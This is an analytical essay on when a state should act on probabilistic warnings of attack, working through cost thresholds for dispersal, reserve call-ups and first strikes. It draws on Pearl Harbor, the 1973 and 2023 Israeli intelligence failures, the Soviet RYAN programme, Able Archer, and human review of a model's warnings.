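Suppose a precaution causes a loss C whether or not the attack comes, and prevents a loss L if it does. If the probability of attack is p, the precaution prevents an average loss of p × L. It is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L.

The state on the border could disperse its aircraft, moving them from a few large bases to many small airfields so that one raid can't destroy them all. Suppose dispersal uses up fuel and training time worth 1 unit, and would save aircraft worth 100 units in an attack. The threshold for dispersing is then a 1 percent chance of attack. At 8.3 percent, the state gives up 1 unit to avoid an average loss of 8.3.

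A first strike needs a different formula because it does most of its harm when no attack was coming. If p is the probability of an attack, B is the gain from striking first when one is coming, and H is the harm when none is, then striking has an average gain of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worth doing only when p is greater than H ÷ (H + B). Suppose that B is 100, and that H is 500 because the state would have started a war that its neighbour did not intend. The threshold is then 500 ÷ 600, or about 83 percent. At a probability of 8.3 percent, the average gain is 8.3 and the average harm is 459.

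Over 10,000 weeks, dispersing the aircraft after each of the model's 109 warnings would cost 109 and prevent losses of 900. Keeping them dispersed all the time would cost 10,000 and prevent losses of 1,000. The warnings are well worth having, even though 92 percent of them are false. Striking after every warning would gain 900 but cause harm of 50,000.

All these costs are inventions, so it is worth trying others.

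| Response | Assumed costs | Action threshold | Does an 8.3% warning justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse aircraft | C 1, L 100 | 1% | Yes |
| Disperse, but save only half the aircraft | C 1, L 50 | 2% | Yes |
| Disperse at five times the cost | C 5, L 100 | 5% | Yes |
| Disperse at ten times the cost | C 10, L 100 | 10% | No |
| Strike first | H 500, B 100 | 83% | No |
| Strike first, with less harm from a mistake | H 100, B 100 | 50% | No |
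| Strike first, with much less harm from a mistake | H 50, B 100 | 33% | No |
| Strike first, with a mistake starting a larger war | H 2,000, B 100 | 95% | No |

At an 8.3 percent chance of attack, dispersal would be worthwhile even if it cost eight times as much as assumed. The warning would justify a first strike only if starting a war by mistake did less than a tenth as much harm as a well-timed strike did good. The state therefore doesn't need accurate cost estimates to make either decision.

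The figures must be much more accurate when the probability is close to the threshold. Finding both blood supplies and a halt in training raises the chance of attack to 90 percent, which is above the threshold for a first strike. If the halt in training had a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 10, the chance would be 82 percent, just below the threshold. Both ratios are judgements, so the decision to start a war would depend on which one was chosen.

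A commander who leaves the aircraft where they are at 8.3 percent is acting as if the harm from dispersing them were more than 8.3 percent of the harm it would prevent in an attack. The decision implies this comparison even though commanders may reasonably object that lives, money and foreign support have no common unit. Israel Tal, Israel's deputy chief of staff, made a similar comparison without numbers shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Tal told his superior, David Elazar, that if they called up the reserves for nothing, they would waste money and spoil people's holidays, which would be "a shame, but not too bad". If they failed to call them up and war came, they would face disaster. Tal's argument is good, but it needs a probability, because without one it would justify calling up the reserves every week.

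Officials can also dismiss a change in risk because the number looks small. In early 1975, Zvi Lanir of the Israeli foreign ministry and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked 19 analysts, academics and officials how the outcome of talks with Egypt would affect the chances of 22 events. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) reports that the ministry's director-general looked at the estimated effect of failed talks on the chance of war with Syria and said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman found this shocking, since a tenth of the losses from an all-out war is a great deal. On the border, avoiding a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of losing the aircraft would justify ten dispersals.

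### When waiting pays

A commander can often wait for corroboration. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new information could change the decision and can arrive while there is still time to respond.

Suppose a satellite will pass over the border in two days and is certain to detect any blood supplies there. Finding them would raise the chance of attack to 47 percent, at which dispersing the aircraft is clearly right. Finding none would lower it to 1.0 percent, at which dispersing roughly breaks even, so the picture could hardly change the decision. If an attack is equally likely on each day of the week, there is a 2.4 percent chance that it comes during the two days of waiting. Waiting would mean accepting an average loss of 2.4 for a chance to save 1, so the state should disperse now. If the satellite would detect the supplies only half the time, a picture without them would leave the chance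 of attack at 4.9 percent, and dispersing would be right whatever the picture showed.

Waiting makes more sense for calling up reserves. Suppose a call-up costs 20, mostly in wages and lost work, and would prevent a loss of 100 on the ground if an attack came. The threshold is then a 20 percent chance of attack, which lies between the current 8.3 percent and the 47 percent the state would estimate if it found blood supplies. Without the picture, the state would not call up its reserves, and its average loss would be 8.3. With the picture, it would call them up in the 16 percent of cases where it found the supplies, at an average cost of 3.1, and would lose an average of 0.8 to attacks in the other cases. The total is about 4, so the picture saves a little over 4 units if it arrives in time.

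A picture may arrive too late to act on. If reservists need two days to reach the front and the attack comes on the third day, a picture taken at the end of the second day can't help. The two days of travel also raise the probability of attack needed to justify calling up reservists immediately, from 20 to 28 percent. Reservists called up today would be in place for an attack on only five of the next seven days, so if an attack came, the call-up would prevent an average loss of 71 instead of 100.

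When the alternative is a first strike, the state loses little by waiting, because an 8.3 percent chance of attack does not justify striking. Finding blood supplies would not be enough to justify it either, so the staff would also have to learn about the neighbour's training.

### From more collection to force

These responses can be ranked from least to most burdensome. The least burdensome is to collect more information, such as by redirecting a satellite or sending a patrol. Collection prevents no losses by itself, so its value comes entirely from improving decisions about the other responses. In the call-up example, the picture is worth about 4 units to the state.

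| Response | Cost or harm if no attack comes | Loss prevented or gain if one does | Action threshold | Warning alone (8.3%) | Blood supplies found (47%) | Training also stopped (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse aircraft | 1 | 100 | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call up reserves | 20 | 100 | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strike first | 500 | 100 | 83% | No | No | Yes |

The table supports a first strike at 90 percent only because it treats each response separately. A state that has already dispersed its aircraft and called up its reserves would lose much less in an attack, so it would gain less by striking first. If the gain fell from 100 to 50, the threshold would rise to 91 percent, and a 90 percent chance of attack would no longer justify a strike. The lesser responses are also reversible, since aircraft can fly home and reservists can go back to work. A strike that meets the threshold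 might still be illegal.

### Pearl Harbor

A precaution with small enough drawbacks can be worth taking against an attack that will probably not happen. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, gives an extreme example by reconstructing the decision US Navy analysts faced in the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

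The analysts did not know where Japan's aircraft carriers were. The model divides the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles and gives each a probability of containing the carriers. It also assigns probabilities to six possible targets, and to whether the carriers would sail for the target immediately or after a delay. Blum and Paté-Cornell based these probabilities on documents from 1941. Before any tracking began, they gave Manila Bay in the Philippines an 86 percent chance of being the target and Oahu a 9.5 percent chance.

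The model starts on 27 November with the carriers in Japanese home waters, where American intelligence had placed them the day before. Every twelve hours, it first moves the probabilities across the map, with the carriers more likely to enter triangles closer to their target. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities, given that American listening stations heard nothing from the carriers. This is a version of a hidden Markov model, in which the true state changes step by step and has to be inferred from imperfect signals.

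Radio silence was evidence of location because it was more likely in some places than in others. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of silence in any half-day at 80 percent in home waters or on the open ocean far from any target, 50 percent near a target, and 20 percent near China or Japan's island territories in the central Pacific, where the analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. Silence could also mean that the Navy's two stations had failed to pick up the signals, and it would mean nothing if neither station was reliable. In the model, the stations had a 70 and a 90 percent chance of being reliable, so the chance that neither was reliable was about 3 percent at the start.

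The carriers' silence was just as likely if they were at home as if they were crossing the empty North Pacific. As the silence continued, the model gave more weight to both a delayed attack on Manila and an immediate attack on Oahu. Naval intelligence concluded on 1 December that the carriers were still in home waters, and did not take the possibility of an immediate attack on Oahu seriously enough.

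The last part of the model determines when to issue an alert. It assigns a loss of 1 to a successful surprise attack on Oahu and a loss of 0.00001 to an alert, and it assumes the defenders need two days to prepare. American commanders wanted war to come as late as possible, so the model discounts future losses by 1.5 percent a day. The discount slightly favors waiting until further delay might leave less than two days to prepare. The model issues an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack.

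The model's estimated probability of an attack on Oahu within seven days was only 2.5 percent even on 6 December, and on 2 December it was too small to show on the chart. The model still issued the alert because its costs imply a threshold of about 1 in 100,000.

Blum and Paté-Cornell chose those values themselves. They found no record of how American commanders weighed an alert against a missed attack, and write that their figures are justified only by their "sense of history". If they had treated an alert as a twentieth as harmful as a missed attack, the simple threshold would have been 5 percent, which the model's estimates never reached. Under the values they chose, 100,000 alerts would have done as much harm as one successful raid. If each alert lasted two days, that many would have kept Oahu on alert for more than 500 years, so a commander who accepted those values would not need a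 model to decide whether to order an alert.

The model also assumes that an attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never a false alarm. That assumption was fair in late 1941, when American leaders considered war with Japan inevitable. But it leaves out the main difficulty on the border, which is that most warnings there are false alarms.

Hindsight may also have helped, because a model can warn only of attacks that somebody has thought to include. The army analysis that supplied the other five targets did not mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because intelligence reports had warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", which they took to include an attack on the American fleet.

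Still, the example shows why a staff shouldn't rank dangers by probability alone. Manila was about nine times as likely a target as Oahu, so a commander who prepared only for the most likely attack would have been unprepared for the one on Oahu.

### Waiting for a clear warning in 1973

American planners often expect *unambiguous warning*, meaning evidence in the last days before a war that leaves no real doubt it is coming. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) argues that they should stop relying on it. Copple describes a meeting where officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define the term without agreeing. Copple wants plans that allow commanders to act on ambiguous warning, based on the adversary's posture and readiness to start a war.

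Pearl Harbor is one of Copple's two main cases. The Navy sent a war warning on 27 November, but the commanders in Hawaii waited for something clearer. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators detected aircraft approaching Oahu. The lieutenant on duty assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. He did not radio the aircraft to check, though doing so would have taken almost no effort.

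The other case is the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. Reservists made up about 80 percent of Israel's ground forces and needed at least 48 hours to mobilise, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had promised enough warning for an orderly call-up, and the army based its defence plans on that promise. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry into the war, found that he had no grounds for the promise.

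Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts were used to seeing its troops there. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for another exercise, and then that it had released 20,000 of them. Zeira's staff also believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel. Copple points out that Egypt had worked around its lack of air power by planning a ground assault across the canal that did not begin with an air campaign against Israeli airfields.

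Elazar, the chief of staff, acted on an ambiguous warning. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that on 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira considered war extremely unlikely. According to Ynet, Elazar later testified that he had agreed the probability was low but thought it was the highest since 1967. This was sound reasoning for a precaution with few drawbacks, because a small probability that has risen can pass a low threshold for action. But he did not call up the reserves, and he and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, underestimated how hard it would be for the regular army to hold out until reservists arrived.

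At 3:50 the next morning, Prime Minister Golda Meir learned that a highly placed source had told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. According to the Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, the full report changed official estimates from "low probability" to near certainty. The war began at about two that afternoon. Israel had about ten hours' warning, but its call-up needed 48.

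The Agranat Commission concluded that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week and, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear, an extensive one by the morning of 5 October. This strongly supports Copple, though by that morning only about 30 hours remained before the attack. Only the earlier, partial call-up would have given the reservists enough time to mobilise in an orderly way.

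On the morning of the war, Elazar also wanted to strike first. According to minutes quoted in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, he told Meir and Dayan that a strike would give Israel a "huge advantage and save many lives". They refused, because the world would see Israel as the aggressor. At 10:15, Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, "although it would make the situation much easier for us", as Mosaic's *Remembering and Understanding the Yom Kippur War* (2014) recounts.

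This refusal is consistent with the formula for a first strike, although the probability of attack was far above 83 percent. Meir and Dayan expected a strike to lose Israel foreign support even if the attack was coming, which reduces B, the gain from striking first. If the diplomatic loss is as large as the military gain, B is zero and the threshold is 100 percent. Better intelligence about the attack would not have changed their decision.

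### The cost of acting on every warning

Copple's two main cases both ended in attack, so we can learn little from them about what a state loses by acting when no attack comes. If Israel had called up its reserves every time Egypt's army was in position to attack, it might have mobilised most of its ground forces every year. On the border, calling up reserves after each of the 109 warnings would cost 2,180 and prevent losses of at most 900. Copple's advice is right for low-cost responses such as dispersal, but a state that followed it for every response would lose more than it saved.

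A large mobilisation can also provoke the attack it is meant to defend against. *Interlude Complacent Alert* lists fear of escalation among the concerns about total mobilisation in October 1973.

Israel had already responded to one warning that year. On 24 April, Zeira told Meir and other ministers about reports that Egypt and Syria might attack within a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. In the usual account, Dayan and Elazar prepared the army for war, while Zeira correctly argued that no war was coming. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a reposted Times of Israel column, describes how insiders then praised Zeira as the one general who had kept calm, and how Dayan and Elazar became reluctant to challenge him. On this account, the spring alert did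 the most harm by giving Zeira more influence in October, when he was wrong.

The spring warning may not have been false. The column reports that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had meant to attack in May but postponed the war because Syria needed time to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, Zeira was right only by luck. However, *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses Egyptian memoirs and the minutes of Israeli meetings to dispute both that Egypt planned to attack then and that Israel mounted an emergency response. It argues that Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent, took measures meant for the medium and long term, and called up reservists for an Independence Day parade. The minutes are better evidence of what the leaders thought at the time than later memories are. If this version is right, the spring of 1973 is a poor example of an expensive false alarm.

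A similar sequence began in September 2023, when some Israeli officers thought that Hamas, which governed Gaza, was likely to launch a limited attack. According to *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), the army sent more infantry to the border, alerted the air force and mobilised reserve intelligence officers. No attack came, and commanders became more confident that Hamas was afraid to fight. Hamas attacked about two weeks later, on 7 October.

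In the hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards in their phones. At 3:03 a.m., Israel's Shin Bet security service warned other agencies that this and other signs might point to offensive activity, according to Michigan Public (2025). But officials were not alarmed, because a similar number of cards had become active at about the same time the year before.

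Senior officers also held back because visible precautions might reveal how Israel knew about the SIM cards, or lead Hamas to think that Israel was about to attack. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) recounts that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, approved an extra drone and asked for troops at two places that worried him, but the main message to commanders was to be discreet. One officer told a senior air force official about the warning signs and asked him to avoid conspicuous measures. The official went back to sleep and woke to the sirens at 6:30.

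A commander can legitimately count the risk to a source as part of a precaution's cost. Suppose that dispersing the border state's aircraft has a one-in-five chance of exposing a source worth 50. That adds 10 to the cost, raising it from 1 to 11, and the threshold for acting rises from 1 to 11 percent, so the model's warning would no longer justify dispersal. But the higher threshold applies only to precautions that the adversary can see. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the Israeli army's own inquiry concluded the army could have raised readiness that night without compromising its sources.

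Waiting for corroboration was also unlikely to help. Military intelligence tried to clarify the signs but could not form a clear picture. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, one of its technical collection systems broke down at 11 p.m. and did not work again until 5 a.m., 90 minutes before the attack. The lack of further evidence reassured officials, although the broken system could have supplied some.

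A state can prepare cheaper and faster responses before a crisis begins. For example, calling up only the reservists who hold the most exposed positions might cost 4 and prevent a loss of 60, which would put the threshold at about 7 percent. The model's warning would then justify this smaller call-up without corroboration. The state could also prepare its regular troops to hold out until the other reservists arrive. The Agranat Commission found that Israel had no detailed plan for this in 1973, because the army had relied on getting enough warning.

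## What happens when the adversary knows about the model or reacts to the alert?

Unlike a storm, an army may change course because of a forecast. Its commanders can learn what the other side watches for and act differently, or see how the other side responds to a warning and react to that. The error rates in the border example (a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate) describe how the neighbour has behaved so far, and the neighbour can change both rates by changing its behaviour.

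### Hiding, feinting and repetition

If the neighbour hides its preparations, fewer attacks set off a warning, so the detection rate falls. The false-alarm rate stays about the same, since the neighbour has nothing to hide in quiet weeks. If the neighbour stages false preparations, the false-alarm rate rises.

An adversary can hold the same exercise repeatedly. At first this causes false alarms. Then the staff gets used to the exercise, or retrains the model not to flag it, and the false alarms stop. But the model now also fails to flag real preparations that look like the exercise. Egypt's yearly exercises near the Suez Canal had much the same effect on Israeli analysts before October 1973.

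The rates below are invented, apart from those in the first row.

| What the neighbour does | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks warned of, out of 10 | False alarms in 10,000 weeks | Share of warnings right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as before | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Hides preparations | 50% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Stages false preparations | 90% | 3% | 9 | 300 | 2.9% |
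| Repeats exercises until the model ignores them | 40% | 1% | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |

Hiding also makes a week without a warning about five times as likely to bring an attack, because five attacks now come unannounced instead of one. A developer who tests the model on past build-ups will not see this increase if the neighbour started adapting only after them.

Indicators that people verify are also vulnerable to deception. Suppose the neighbour learns that the staff looks for blood supplies, and hides them before two out of every three attacks for which it moves them. Finding blood supplies after a warning then raises the chance of attack to 23 percent instead of 47, and finding none lowers it to 6.5 percent instead of 1.0.

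The expensive steps that Grabo valued, such as a mass call-up of reservists, are also hard to fake, whereas a false radio message is easy to send. Hiding some preparations also harms the attacker. An army that leaves its field hospitals at home to avoid detection, for example, will have nowhere to treat its wounded. A staff can assess how difficult or damaging it would be for an adversary to fake or hide each of the model's inputs, and limit how much the easily manipulated ones affect the estimate. Keeping the inputs secret also helps, though this is difficult with commercial software that the neighbour may be able to buy.

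An adversary may also corrupt the data directly. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes two kinds of attack. Spoofing feeds a trained network false data that it misidentifies with high confidence, so a high model score doesn't rule out spoofing. Data poisoning tampers with the training data, so that the model learns the wrong thing long before any crisis. Either could hide real preparations or create the appearance of false ones. In 2019 there was no known solution to spoofing, although training on false examples could reduce the risk somewhat.

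Synthetic images are a particular problem for systems that read news and social media, because many accounts can repeat one forged picture. The staff can trace each item to its origin, as they would to avoid double counting, and rely most on sensors that the state controls.

### When a warning prevents the attack

If the state calls up its reserves after a warning, and the neighbour sees this and cancels its attack, the log will record a false alarm even though the warning was right and served its purpose. This is the *warning paradox*, and it can ruin a model trained on the log.

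Suppose that in 171 weeks the model warns and the staff then finds blood supplies. On the earlier figures, the neighbour plans to attack in 81 of those weeks, or 47 percent. This is above the 20 percent threshold for calling up reserves, so the state calls them up every time. Suppose also that calling them up deters two out of three planned attacks.

| | Attack | No attack | Apparent chance of attack |
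|---|---|---|---|
| What the neighbour planned | 81 | 90 | 47% |
| What the log shows | 27 | 144 | 16% |

A model retrained on this log will give a 16 percent chance of attack the next time the same evidence appears. That is below the threshold, so the state does not call up its reserves and the neighbour has no reason to cancel its attack. Later retraining would correct the estimate, but only after several attacks on an unprepared country.

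The 16 percent is correct as the chance of attack *if the state calls up its reserves*. To decide whether to call them up, the commander needs the chance of attack if the state does not, which is still 47 percent.

To tell the two apart, the staff has to record not only warnings and outcomes but also the date of each precaution, the date when the neighbour could first have seen it, and what the neighbour's army did next. Deterrence is a reasonable explanation if fuel and ammunition were still arriving at the border until the day after the call-up and then went back, but not if the troops had started going home two days before the call-up. Intercepted orders, defectors and captured documents may settle some cases years later.

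Warnings that led to no visible response are a useful comparison because they show what happens when the adversary has nothing to react to. The comparison is imperfect because a state tends to respond to the warnings that worry it most.

Many cases will stay unresolved. The developer can label them "unknown" instead of "no attack", then train the model with and without them to see how much its estimates change. The staff should also decide in advance what would count as evidence of deterrence, so that a vendor can't describe every false alarm as an attack its product prevented.

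### Two models that read each other's alerts

A precaution can also frighten the neighbour into taking precautions of its own. Suppose the neighbour has a similar model and plans no attack. Relations are tense, so the neighbour puts the chance that the state will attack it this week at 1 percent. In each model, the other side's dispersal of aircraft and its call-up of reserves are indicators with a likelihood ratio of 10 each. Then the state's model gives a false alarm.

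| Step | What happens | State's estimate that the neighbour will attack | Neighbour's estimate that the state will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state's model gives a false alarm, and the state disperses its aircraft | 8.3% | 1% |
| 2 | The neighbour sees this and disperses its own | 8.3% | 9% |
| 3 | The state sees this and calls up its reserves | 47% | 9% |
| 4 | The neighbour sees this and calls up its own | 47% | 50% |
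| 5 | The state sees the neighbour's call-up | 90% | 50% |

The state now puts the chance of attack at 90 percent, although neither side has planned one. This is above the 83 percent threshold for a first strike and just under the 91 percent threshold for a state whose aircraft and reserves were already in place. The one-point difference is small, given that all the ratios are guesses.

Verification would not have helped, because the neighbour's aircraft have in fact dispersed and its reservists are reporting for duty. The mistake is in the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 may be right for a neighbour that disperses its aircraft for no apparent reason, but a neighbour that has just watched the state disperse would probably do the same whether or not it planned to attack. The ratio is then close to 1, as it was for units that left their barracks during an exercise, so the state's estimate barely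 rises above 8.3 percent and it does not call up its reserves. To correct the ratio, the model needs a record of what the state's own forces have done and when.

### The Soviet RYAN programme

In the late Cold War, the Soviet Union feared an American nuclear attack and built both a computer model and a worldwide system for collecting indicators of one. Both were called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". The fullest declassified account of the computer model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Parts of the report are still secret.

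The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. It had a database of 40,000 weighted items. The individual items and weights are not public, but the items reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

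The program fixed the total power of the United States at 100 and measured Soviet power on the same scale. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 but preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, reportedly received results monthly. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

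A score of 45 meant the Soviet Union had 45 percent of American power, not that there was a 45 percent chance of attack. KGB analysts treated it as a warning because they assumed the United States might strike if it ever became decisively stronger. They had no past nuclear attacks between great powers to test this assumption or the weights against. The score could fall simply because the Soviet economy was doing badly, and it would have been about the same in the week of an attack as the week before.

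Soviet leaders may still have found the computer model persuasive. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that it appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. Memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941 also influenced the programme, according to a CIA study (1997). It is unclear how much the score affected the Politburo's decisions. A partly censored passage of the board's report mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no sign that the model was tied to any military plan.

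### Asking for signs of attack

The collection effort began in May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. The KGB ordered officers abroad to watch government buildings and military bases, as well as blood banks, slaughterhouses, post offices, and the movement of gold, jewellery and paintings. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) grouped the signs into categories, including military, civil-defence and economic.

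*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, reports that the catalogue contained 292 indicators, some of which concerned the White House car park. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, reported in 1986 that it was covering 226 of them. The surviving documents don't rank or weight the indicators, or specify how many would have amounted to a warning. The Soviet Union had a weighted model of national power, but apparently no agreed way to turn these indicators into a probability of attack.

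At least one indicator on a long, unweighted list will nearly always be present. If each of the 292 indicators appeared for innocent reasons in only 2 percent of weeks, independently of the others, an average week would contain about six. A week with none would occur about once every seven years.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. This is good practice in principle, because headquarters can then tell whether a station found nothing or did not look. But headquarters praised alarming reports. When the London station passed on a story about a local blood donor campaign, Moscow singled it out as especially interesting. In March 1984, the station sent a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". As usual in KGB reporting, the cables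 did not give specific sources.

The London officers who worked on this did not believe an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong, and thought their own station's alarmist reports might be partly to blame. They kept sending what Moscow wanted. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried.

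If an officer will send an alarming report whether or not an attack is coming, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of attack. Moscow treated such reports as new evidence. A modern staff could repeat the mistake by having a language model search the news for signs of attack but not for signs that no attack is coming.

In RYAN, the KGB and the Stasi also treated NATO's defensive measures as indicators of an attack. They had good sources inside NATO and knew in detail about its "crisis management" system, which NATO had designed to detect a Soviet-led attack in time to mount a defence. Schaefer and colleagues recount that the two services simply declared that NATO could use the same system to prepare an attack.

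### How close did Able Archer come to war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes that year's scenario, in which a war that began in Yemen gradually drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Actual relations between the superpowers were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

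The case that the exercise was dangerous rests mainly on what Soviet forces did. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, they moved nuclear weapons from storage to their units by helicopter and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. They also suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reports that fighter-bombers in East Germany stood on 24-hour alert loaded with nuclear bombs. The board thought some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an attack under cover of the exercise, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It also conceded that the depth of this fear was hard to gauge and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation.

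The historian Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the Able Archer exercise did not bring the two sides close to war. Most accounts that say it did trace back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He remembered a telegram suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun, but no copy has been found in the archives. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic business. East German and Czechoslovak files show that both countries' intelligence services knew the exercise's script and regarded it as routine. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. The Soviets would have been unlikely to end the alert then if they expected a real strike. He also notes that the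 General Staff had readily accepted Petrov's judgement in September that a missile warning was false.

Both cases have gaps. The KGB's archives are closed, and retired Soviet officials have reasons to deny that they panicked. American records are also incomplete, and the National Security Archive reports that the State Department has removed some Able Archer documents from its official published history. Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders never came close to ordering a nuclear attack, since the Politburo's routine business is very hard to explain otherwise. But it is fairly clear that some Soviet air units went on an unusual alert, which could have been dangerous if NATO had put its own forces on alert in response.

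NATO did not match the Soviet alert, largely because Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of American air forces in Europe, saw it and advised against raising American readiness. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) quotes him later asking what might have happened if the Americans had begun "a precautionary generation of forces". That would have been the third step in the two-state example. The board judged that the officers had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". It also heard from many American officials who had been unable to match their own side's secret military activity with possible Soviet reactions.

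The board mainly criticized the analysts who concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. It wanted estimates to weigh each plausible explanation by both its likelihood and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Setting an action threshold involves the same reasoning. Even if genuine Soviet fear was the less likely explanation, it justified some precautions that took little effort, such as telling commanders how an exercise might look from Moscow.

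RYAN's computer system probably contributed little to Soviet decisions that November. Even by the board's figures, the score had still not reached the critical level of 40 a year later. About a month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about the project had yet to be made, and Miles concludes that it was still mostly research. But the network of officers was already working, so alarming reports could reach Moscow without a finished computer system.

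### When better warning calms a crisis

A warning system can also show that no attack is coming. Miles gives two reasons why Soviet-bloc observers stayed fairly calm during Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. According to an officer of the Soviet General Staff, the Soviet military also listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed it would recognise a real order.

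In the two-state example, the neighbour's estimate of the chance of attack rose to 9 percent when it saw the state's aircraft disperse. If it also had a source with a 95 percent chance of noticing preparations for an attack, and that source found none, its estimate would fall to 0.5 percent. If the neighbour had the same threshold for dispersing aircraft as the state, it would then keep its own aircraft where they were, and the loop would end.

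Better systems can also give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues argue that well-used automation could do this in nuclear operations, though they warn that people may defer to it too readily in a crisis. The board estimated that new radars and satellites raised Soviet warning of American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30 in the early 1980s. But Soviet planners believed that the new Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow, which would have cut the warning to about 8 minutes, although the city was out of range by American figures.

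A state can try to reassure its neighbour by announcing exercises and keeping senior leaders out of them. In 1983, the White House kept President Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to show that it was only a rehearsal. These gestures have limited value as evidence, because a state planning a surprise attack could make them too. Rupp's reports and the circuit signals were better evidence because NATO had not meant the other side to have them and would have cut off both if it had known.

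## Are human analysts a reliable check on a machine's warning?

Many governments promise that people will keep control over the use of force, so an analyst will normally review a model's warning before a commander acts on it. Human judgement helped in 1983, when Perroots advised against matching the Soviet alert. But reviewers can accept a false warning because a machine produced it, or reject a correct one because it conflicts with what they already believe.

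### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can improve on the model's estimate only by using information the model did not have. An analyst may know that the neighbour's army is rehearsing for a national parade, which would explain the extra trains. Another may recognise that two of the reports behind the warning came from an informant who has exaggerated before. A reviewer who can order a drone flight can also get evidence that did not exist when the model ran.

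The reviewer's approval is evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the share of real warnings the reviewer approves, divided by the share of false alarms the reviewer approves. Over 10,000 weeks, the model gives 9 real warnings and about 100 false alarms. The table shows what different reviewers might do with them. The approval rates are invented, and the last row repeats the earlier figures for blood supplies.

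| What the reviewer does | Real warnings approved | False alarms approved | Share of approved warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Rejects half, at random | 4.5 | 50 | 8.3% |
| Reads the model's summary and rejects the oddest cases | 8.1 | 80 | 9.2% |
| Orders new imagery and approves only if it shows blood supplies | 8.1 | 9 | 47% |

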